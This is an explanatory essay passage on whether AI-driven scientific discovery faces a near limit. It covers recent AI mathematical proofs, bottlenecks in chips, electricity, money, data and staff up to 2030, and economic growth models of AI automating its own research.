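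Checking a proof is much quicker than understanding it, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from this one. If people must understand a result before building on it, that delay could slow later work. In Weitzman's model, growth is similarly limited more by the ability to process ideas than by the supply of them. But the shorter Lean version and the exposition of PSI's proof appeared within days or weeks, so AI tools and determined experts can reduce the delay.

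### Proofs that set limits

Several of the new theorems prove limits. Multiplying two tables of numbers, called matrices, is one of the most common computations, and AI systems spend most of their computing on it. For two n × n matrices, the method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and others later lowered it to 2.37. Many experts expected it to fall to 2.

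OpenAI's October release contained a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the company gave a partly machine-checked proof on 24 November that no method can have a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Also on 24 November, OpenAI found the best possible growth rate for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The table gives rough step counts without constant factors, which can be large.

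| Computation | Steps, best method before October 2026 | Steps, best possible growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices | 13 million | 5.6 million |
| Fourier transform of a million numbers | 20 million | 4.5 million |

These results are fair evidence for the view that discovery is nearly complete. They close two lines of research that had been open since the 1960s, and by this count the old methods were already within a factor of five of the optimum. But the limits apply only to these tasks, and a new AI program can still save computing by multiplying fewer matrices.

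Solving a famous problem may also have little practical effect. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes a new method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The three computer scientists who published it credit OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its main ideas. For n connections, the best earlier method of this kind took about n × α(n) steps, and the new one takes about n. The problem had been open for decades, but α(n) grows so slowly that it stays at or below 4 for any network that could exist. Leech and colleagues similarly see no practical use for the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

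New results can also open further questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that mathematicians had already built on its model's May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Four other papers in the October release cite the weaker Riemann result. It is too early to know whether such follow-up work will be as important as the original problems.

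### Physics, biology, medicine and materials

The investor Peter Thiel has argued for fifteen years that progress since 1970 has been spectacular in computing but has stalled in the physical world. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* sets this argument beside a result that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 obtained in February 2026 about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists use numbers called amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is, and they had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes was zero. GPT-5.2 derived and proved a formula showing that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles' directions of travel line up in a certain way. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading physicist who had been curious about the problem for fifteen years, called the formulas strikingly simple.

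This discovery concerns an existing theory and was made by calculation, so it resembles the mathematical results. The same is true of AI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air and water. OpenAI solved the long-standing problem about these equations in September, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November. Engineers had been solving the equations approximately for decades without a solution to this problem.

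Discoveries about molecules, cells and materials have to pass through more stages. An AI system can propose millions of candidates in days, but each is a guess until someone makes and tests it, and even a successful test may not lead to a product.

AI systems have contributed to confirmed discoveries in biology and materials science, but the three described here were not products. In 2025, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to generate and screen more than 36 million possible antibiotic compounds, but made only 24 of them. Seven selectively killed the intended bacteria, and two of those worked against infections in mice. The same year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write about 300 complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses. Microsoft's MatterGen system designed a material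 with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory in China made it and measured 169.

Results from patients take longer. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein for a disease that scars the lungs and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. Insilico selected the molecule after a search of roughly 18 months, and the trial results were published about four years later, in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had only 71 patients across four groups, so it is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works.

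Progress is faster where a robot can run the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells. An automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%. This improved a known process, but the improvement was measured in experiments.

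The clearest examples of discoveries in use come from computing, where a company can install a better program as soon as it passes its tests. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving programs, had found a better rule for assigning work to computers in its data centres. By then Google had used the rule for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity.

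AI systems have so far produced nothing in experimental science as dramatic as the mathematical proofs. This is more likely because the tests take longer than because less remains to be found. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but a drug trial has to wait for patients to improve or get worse. The mathematical results are also only months old, and a drug designed in October 2026 by an AI system of similar ability could hardly have reached patients by December.

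### How fast the systems are improving

The test will become more informative as AI systems improve. METR tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2026 it reported that the horizon on mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year, compared with every seven months in its original analysis. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Because systems fail half the time on tasks of this length, someone still needs to check their output.

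In a separate assessment that month, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI's help with the research.

Neither study counts discoveries, but the assessment of Anthropic is relevant to progress in AI research. A doubling of the pace suggests that researchers' time had been a constraint and that plenty of improvements remained, because extra help would have brought little extra progress if the field had nearly run out of useful ideas.

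### More papers on fewer topics

Evidence from science as a whole is less encouraging. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues compared scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and later papers building on the same work engaged with one another 22% less.

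Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists towards established topics with plenty of data. If so, AI could bring familiar fields to diminishing returns sooner by speeding up work in them, while leaving new fields unexplored. Funders could change this limit, because it would come from where people look rather than from what exists to be found. The personal benefits to scientists who use AI are also hard to interpret, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Most of the papers studied also date from before AI systems could carry out research on their own. OpenAI's October results covered most areas of mathematics, though the model worked on problems that people had already posed.

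Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) to see what happened when scientists began writing with language models. Authors who adopted the models went on to post between about a third and three fifths more papers, depending on the repository. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose tended to be of higher quality, as measured by whether they were later published. This relationship reversed in AI-assisted papers, so reviewers can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of careful work.

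A surge in papers is therefore poor evidence of a surge in discoveries, and may even hide some discoveries by giving reviewers more to read. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that people who used AI-assisted search read a wider range of earlier work, including more books and less-cited papers. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found a narrowing, but they measured what scientists write about rather than what they read.

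### What solved problems imply about a limit

The proofs are strong evidence against the idea that little was left to discover in mathematics and theoretical computer science. People who held that idea had mistaken difficulty for a limit. Stent thought mathematics was endless but doubted that the human brain could cope with its future, and the AI results fit both views. They also weaken the case for Horgan's doubts about whether AI would bring genuine breakthroughs.

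These results do not all support Huebner's explanation equally. People might have failed to solve a problem because it was beyond them, because they lacked time to learn the necessary methods, or because they had stopped trying. Experts were still making progress on the Unique Games and Aaronson-Ambainis conjectures, so AI may have saved them only a few years. The Riemann hypothesis and the lower bound for matrix multiplication are better evidence, since people had worked on both for generations and saw no way forward.

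The inference is weaker for technology. A mathematician can pose endless true or false questions whether or not the answers are useful, but an invention has to work, at a price somebody will pay. AI systems also do best at present on problems that are stated precisely and have solutions that can be checked reliably. Open problems in mathematics meet those conditions, but nobody has a list of undiscovered technologies to give these systems.

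For fields that depend on experiments, a better test would compare success rates before and after AI systems propose far more drugs or materials. If at least as large a share of the candidates work as before, then a shortage of good candidates had been holding those fields back. If the share falls so far that the number of successes hardly rises, even with enough laboratories to test every promising candidate, that would be evidence of an approaching limit.

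## Forecasts that AI's own inputs will run short by about 2030

AI systems can keep making discoveries only if companies keep building and running better ones, which takes chips, electricity, money, data and skilled researchers. Developers' use of these inputs has grown at rates that cannot last. Some forecasters therefore expect AI progress to reach a turning point around 2030, however much remains to be discovered.

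### Todd's argument

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made this case in the charity's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He attributes recent progress to more computing power and better algorithms. The computing power used to train a leading model has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made the same amount of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together they have raised effective compute about twelvefold a year.

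Todd expects these trends to last until at least 2028, after which chips, electricity and researchers will become harder to add. He argues that by then, either AI will earn enough to pay for its own expansion and do much of the research, or progress will slow markedly. He expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032.

He estimates that if computing power grew by only about 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in research staff also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven. A simple calculation gives results within both ranges. Effective compute that grows twelvefold a year increases 144-fold in two years. If computing power grew 1.56-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, the same gain would take ln 144 / ln (1.56 × 3), or 3.2 years. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would take 5.8 years.

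This would be a limit on inputs. Further improvements would still be possible, and a developer that somehow kept tripling its computing power could keep finding them at the same pace as before.

Todd acknowledges that the choice between transformation and slowdown is a simplification. He gives very rough odds of 40% that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% that it has them later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of fairly normal growth. In the second case, progress slows but AI still transforms research.

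### Epoch AI's changing estimates

Before Todd wrote, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, had studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. Its 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, covered power, chips, data and the "latency wall", a minimum training time that arises because some calculations have to wait for others. According to the news site The Decoder, the study found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations could be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. It identified power and chips as the biggest obstacles.

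Growth has since kept up with that path. Epoch AI estimates that it has been about fivefold a year since 2020, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A 400-fold increase from there would take 3.7 years at that pace and reach the 2030 figure in early 2029. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concluded that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy could keep growing to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

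Other Epoch researchers were less optimistic that year. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer, so investors wait longer to learn whether their last investment paid off. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds roughly a year to the lead time. On this reasoning, the value of a single developer's computing equipment would reach $1 trillion in about 2035, not 2030.

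That forecast started from 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's computing stock. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so the slowdown has not yet reached OpenAI. Builders can also beat the usual schedules, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

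Supply of AI chips has grown quickly partly because manufacturers switched production from other chips. TSMC used to devote most of its advanced capacity to mobile phones, but Todd estimates that AI chips now take about half. Their share can double only once more. After that, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which depends on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. Todd thinks ASML may support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

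Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and that customers still wanted more. If work on a new factory started now and took four to five years, the factory would not relieve a shortage before 2030.

The leading developers also have some room to grow faster than total supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would reach 80% in just under five years, after which they could hardly grow faster than the industry.

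Memory is a more immediate problem. AI systems produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and must read the model's stored numbers from memory at each step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose stored numbers fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes about 0.9 milliseconds, during which much of the processors' capacity may sit idle. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

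Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it comes from indirect evidence such as Google's reported usage. Such a gap cannot keep widening, because as it grows, prices rise and users switch to smaller models.

Ordinary computer memory has become scarce too. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. The shortage persisted through 2026, and in December Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity. Alderson expects supply to improve substantially when new factories open in 2028, which would ease this limit before 2030.

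### Electricity and grid connections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that those focused on AI used 50% more. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's November 2026 outlook projects data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That is about twice what they use now.

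Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's forecast of world electricity consumption as 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 28,200 in 2025. On that forecast, data centres would still use only about 3% of the total in 2030 and account for about a tenth of the increase.

The difficulty is delivering so much power to particular places. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, identifies grids as the bottleneck and reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. For comparison, all the AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

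PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a 2025 extrapolation by Epoch in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 needs two million chips, $200 billion and, at a single site, 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Epoch thought developers would probably find the chips and the money but might not find enough power.

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that AI data centres' demand swings quickly, which strains gas plants, so operators are adding batteries. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers can also outbid other users, and Todd thinks they could pay two or three times as much. He estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A tenfold increase from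 there would require 40%, so power could become a serious constraint between 2028 and 2030 even for buyers willing to pay more.

### Money

Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest data-centre operators have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Suppose AI spending is 0.9% of world output in 2026 and grows by 70% a year, while world output grows by 5% a year in current dollars. After n years,

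share of world output = 0.9% × (1.70 / 1.05)ⁿ

| Year | AI spending (trillions of dollars) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| 2027 | 1.7 | 1.5% |
| 2028 | 2.9 | 2.4% |
| 2029 | 4.9 | 3.8% |
| 2030 | 8.4 | 6.2% |
| 2031 | 14.2 | 10.0% |

AI spending would pass 5% of world output in 2030 and exceed all of it by 2036. The world currently invests about a quarter of its output, including in homes, roads and factories, so even the 2031 figure would take about two fifths of all investment.

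Under a more cautious forecast, this happens only slightly later. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* reports a Bank of America projection that implies growth of about 45% a year from the same starting point. At that rate, spending passes 5% of world output in 2032.

Investors might stop much earlier, since the spending already consumes most of the largest operators' profits. They might continue if AI earns enough. Todd puts the leading AI companies' revenue at around $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled each year. Four more years of tripling would bring it to $8.1 trillion a year, close to the table's spending figure for 2030, but customers would then be paying AI companies about 6% of world output.

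Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing rapidly. If chips give 30% more computing power per dollar each year and spending grows by 70% a year, purchases of computing power double every ten or eleven months. If spending grows only as fast as world output, they double every 27 months. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies could keep adding better chips and could train new models even with a fixed amount of computing power.

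### Training data

Developers trained early language models mainly on text from the Internet. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that models would use roughly the whole stock of public human-written text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

*Reinforcement learning* has made that date less important. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers can also use the correct solutions to train the next model. The results have come faster than Todd expected. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had mastered it by September 2026.

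Reinforcement learning relies much less on data and more on computing power. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it very quickly. It now uses more than half, so it can't grow much faster than total training compute.

It also works best where a computer can check the answer. For other tasks, AI systems can get data through practice, such as by making purchases or running experiments, and learn from each success or failure. The supply of such data is unlimited, but collecting it can be slow. A system learning to run a business may have to wait months to see whether a decision was right. The data limit is therefore likely to last longest in work with slow or unclear results, and no one has a reliable date for when it will end.

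### Research staff

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, doubling slightly faster than every 15 months. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years. Not all OpenAI employees do research, but the pattern fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady percentage growth takes ever more researchers. If OpenAI kept growing tenfold every four years, it would have 300,000 employees in 2033. Todd thinks the research workforce can keep growing quickly until the end of the decade, and that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s.

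AI systems could remove this limit by doing the research themselves. Todd cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25, and seven months later by a factor of 4. But coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half of their time and becomes ten times faster, their total output rises only about 1.8-fold.

In the LessWrong discussion *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, one participant thinks that scaling up existing methods could fairly soon have the same effect as a tenfold increase in research labour. Another replies that machine-learning experiments are limited mainly by computing power, not engineers' time. If so, a chip shortage would slow AI systems doing research as much as it would slow human researchers. But the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that labour matters too.

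### More progress from the same inputs

Better efficiency is another way around the shortages. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Hardware design helps too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips also remain far from their physical limits.

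These gains explain why a shortage of computing power need not halt progress, but they partly depend on computing power themselves. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and with less computing power they can run fewer or smaller ones. But a shortage also gives companies more reason to look for savings. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, because developers have not yet had to work for long without rapid growth in computing power.

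### An S-curve fitted to AI systems and papers

A different forecast relies on counts of AI's output. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models the history of AI as three overlapping waves, each with its own logistic curve. The sum of these curves was fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fitted curve for the current wave rises fastest in mid-2024 and approaches a ceiling of about 1,665 systems.

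They conclude that this wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges". The end date comes from a formula:

end of wave = m + 2 × π × w / √3

Here m is the midpoint and w sets the width of the curve. With m = 2024.46 and w = 4.33, the wave ends in 2040, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. A separate fit to AI papers puts the end in 2036. On the curve for systems, developers would still add about 66 well-known systems in 2030, compared with 96 a year at the peak.

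The data stop just before the supposed midpoint, so they contain none of the predicted slowdown. Jin and colleagues found that their model fitted much better than a simple exponential, with an R² of 0.9996 against 0.945. But a curve used for financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date, reached 0.9995. Its percentage errors were larger, but it shows that a curve without a ceiling can also fit the data closely.

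Counts of models and papers are also weak evidence of what AI can do. A count gives GPT-4 the same weight as a modest improvement on an older system. If companies build fewer but much more capable models, the count grows more slowly while capability rises. The number of papers can fall because companies keep results secret, or rise because AI makes papers easier to write. The ceiling also depends on what the list includes, as it did with Huebner's innovations. Epoch's public database, which is not limited to famous systems, now includes more than 3,700 models.

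Such a midpoint can be misleading. The fit for papers on language processing puts the fastest growth in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the end of the wave in 2030, yet language models have improved greatly since 2022.

Rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 does not by itself contradict the forecast, because the curve for systems still puts additions at about 93% of their peak in late 2026. But if the curve described capability, yearly gains should have begun to shrink. Instead, METR's time horizon grew faster than before, and AI systems solved famous mathematical problems. Jin and colleagues could reply that reinforcement learning is the kind of innovation they said would change the forecast. However, they do not define what counts as such an innovation, so their forecast is difficult to test.

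## What a near or distant limit would do to the rate of AI-driven change

How much AI changes the world depends on how much it can speed up research and how much is left to discover. Faster research could bring rapid change for generations if plenty remains, but would bring only a short burst if little does. Adding a ceiling to economists' standard equation for the speed of technological progress shows how much these outcomes differ.

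### The growth equation

Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995, and most studies of AI and growth start from it:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, no work is duplicated, and doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that the same number of researchers can achieve.

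For growth to stay steady, S^λ must rise as fast as A^β, which gives

steady growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

Economists call the ratio λ/β the *returns to research*. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates it at 0.32 for the US economy using figures from Bloom and colleagues, and at 0.25 using its own calculation. At 0.32, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology improving by 1.3% a year. If effort stopped growing, technology would still improve, but ever more slowly. If λ is 1, its growth rate would halve by the time technology had improved by 25%.

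### When AI speeds up its own improvement

No country can keep multiplying its human researchers, but a company can run more copies of an AI system. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let A now stand for the efficiency of that software. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so S equals A times a constant, c, that depends on the number of chips. The equation becomes

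growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the returns to research are above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves (hyperbolic growth). If the returns are below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the AI researchers' productivity, and growth slows. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes one year and that λ is 1.

| Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
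|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | Takes 15% longer | 21 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.07 | Takes 4% less time | 8 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 3.3 years |

Crossing the threshold of 1 therefore makes little difference at first. At a value of 1.07, a casual observer might not notice the acceleration for years, while a value of 2 would transform AI within three or four years.

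### Estimates of the returns

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change and how much each accepted change improves its play. The other studies cover AI itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later estimates appear in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

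| Study | Kind of software | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several kinds | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | AI systems doing fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

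The estimates for software are several times higher than those for the whole economy, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates also rest on little data. Tadepalli's, for example, is the ratio of two growth rates. The computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the number of research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates these are 92% and 86%, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.07. Other published estimates of the fall in computing power differ by as much as a factor of ten.

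The historical estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help a great deal at large scale but little at small scale. If computing power stopped growing, software might therefore improve more slowly than the estimates suggest.

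Experiments also need computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour could replace it. Labour could readily replace computing power in one of their models, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest systems. Under the second model, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

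Tadepalli also questions the idea that AI research depends only on the total amount of effort. If it did, enough first-year students could together match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems must become cheaper to run and able to do a growing share of research tasks, and acceleration lasts only if both happen fast enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, acceleration lasted in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that gains in running efficiency were the weaker of the two factors in 80% of cases.

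Cunningham and colleagues approach the same question through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the productivity of AI research, which is about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, but that the figure is rising. Their paper appeared in September 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so the 9% may already be out of date.

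### Adding a ceiling

None of these equations has a ceiling. One way to add one is to multiply the growth rate by the unused share of the ceiling K, as in the logistic curve:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β) × (1 − A/K)

The last factor hardly matters while technology is far below the ceiling. At 2% a year, technology doubles in 35 years, or in 3.5 if research runs ten times as fast. Ten doublings, which improve technology about 1,000-fold, then take 35 years instead of 350. But the last factor shrinks as technology approaches the ceiling, and eventually outweighs the faster research. At 90% of K, it is 0.1, which exactly cancels a tenfold speed-up and returns growth to 2% a year.

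Faster research brings a technology to its ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling. A technology at 90% of its ceiling can improve by only 11%, whether that takes a century or a month. AI could raise an economic limit, though, if it also made research and manufacturing cheaper.

Huebner's forecast illustrates how little a speed-up could add close to a limit. On his curve, technology goes from 90% of the limit in 2018 to 95% in 2038. Research that ran ten times as fast would make the same progress in two years. That progress consists of about 425 events of the kind in his chronology, so roughly 210 would occur each year, five times the highest rate on his curve. Yet the level of technology would rise by less than 6%, and the amount left to discover would halve.

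During those two years, people would see discoveries arrive faster than ever before, shortly before they ran out. We would therefore expect an initial burst of AI discoveries whether the limit is near or distant. The difference would appear later, in whether the pace held up or collapsed once the easiest remaining problems were solved.

A ceiling also stops self-sustaining acceleration well before technology reaches it. In the equation for AI software with the ceiling added, growth is fastest when A/K, the level of technology as a share of the ceiling, equals (λ − β) / (1 + λ − β). If λ is 1, growth peaks at a third of the ceiling with returns of 2, but at only 6% of the ceiling, four doublings below it, with returns of 1.07. When returns are only slightly above 1, growth can therefore accelerate only while technology is far below the ceiling.

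Individual components of AI systems can reach their own limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can be improved at most twofold. AI may be very good at finding such gains because they are easy to check. If so, AI progress would come in what they call "growth spurts", each ending when the component nears its limit or another component starts to hold the system back.

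### How slow steps limit the speed-up

A tenfold speed-up of research is a strong assumption, since AI may speed up only some of the work. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was,

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With half the work ten times faster, this gives 1 / 0.55, or 1.8.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Tenfold faster | A thousandfold faster | Instant |
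|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Better AI hardly helps once the half of research that AI doesn't speed up takes nearly all the time. To make research as a whole ten times faster, AI has to speed up at least 90% of it.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in 2019. As machines make some goods and services very cheap, people spend a shrinking share of their income on them and a growing share on whatever still needs human work. In *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns*, Lindsey (2023) quotes their conclusion that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". He accepts that AI could free invention from its dependence on population, but doubts that growth would explode while people still had to do part of the work.

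Charles Jones now calls the slow steps *weak links*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of these links. Some historical evidence supports this. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

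Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) finds that, for any given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people, so a task's productivity grows faster once machines take it over. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that this accounts for about half of past growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) highlights simulations in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

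### Whether the slow steps will last

The weak-link calculation assumes that the slow share of the work stays the same, but AI may shrink it. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. If people start with half the work, four doublings would leave them with about 1%, raising the maximum speed-up from 2-fold to nearly 80-fold. At the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, four doublings would take a little over a year.

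This estimate assumes that tasks differ only in length, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. It is therefore weak evidence about decisions that depend on judgement, or about experiments in which cells have to grow. But it shows why a bottleneck that looks severe today may not last long.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that help one another, with rising output paying for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere make growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. Jones therefore agrees with Davidson's group on much of the theory, and they disagree mainly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

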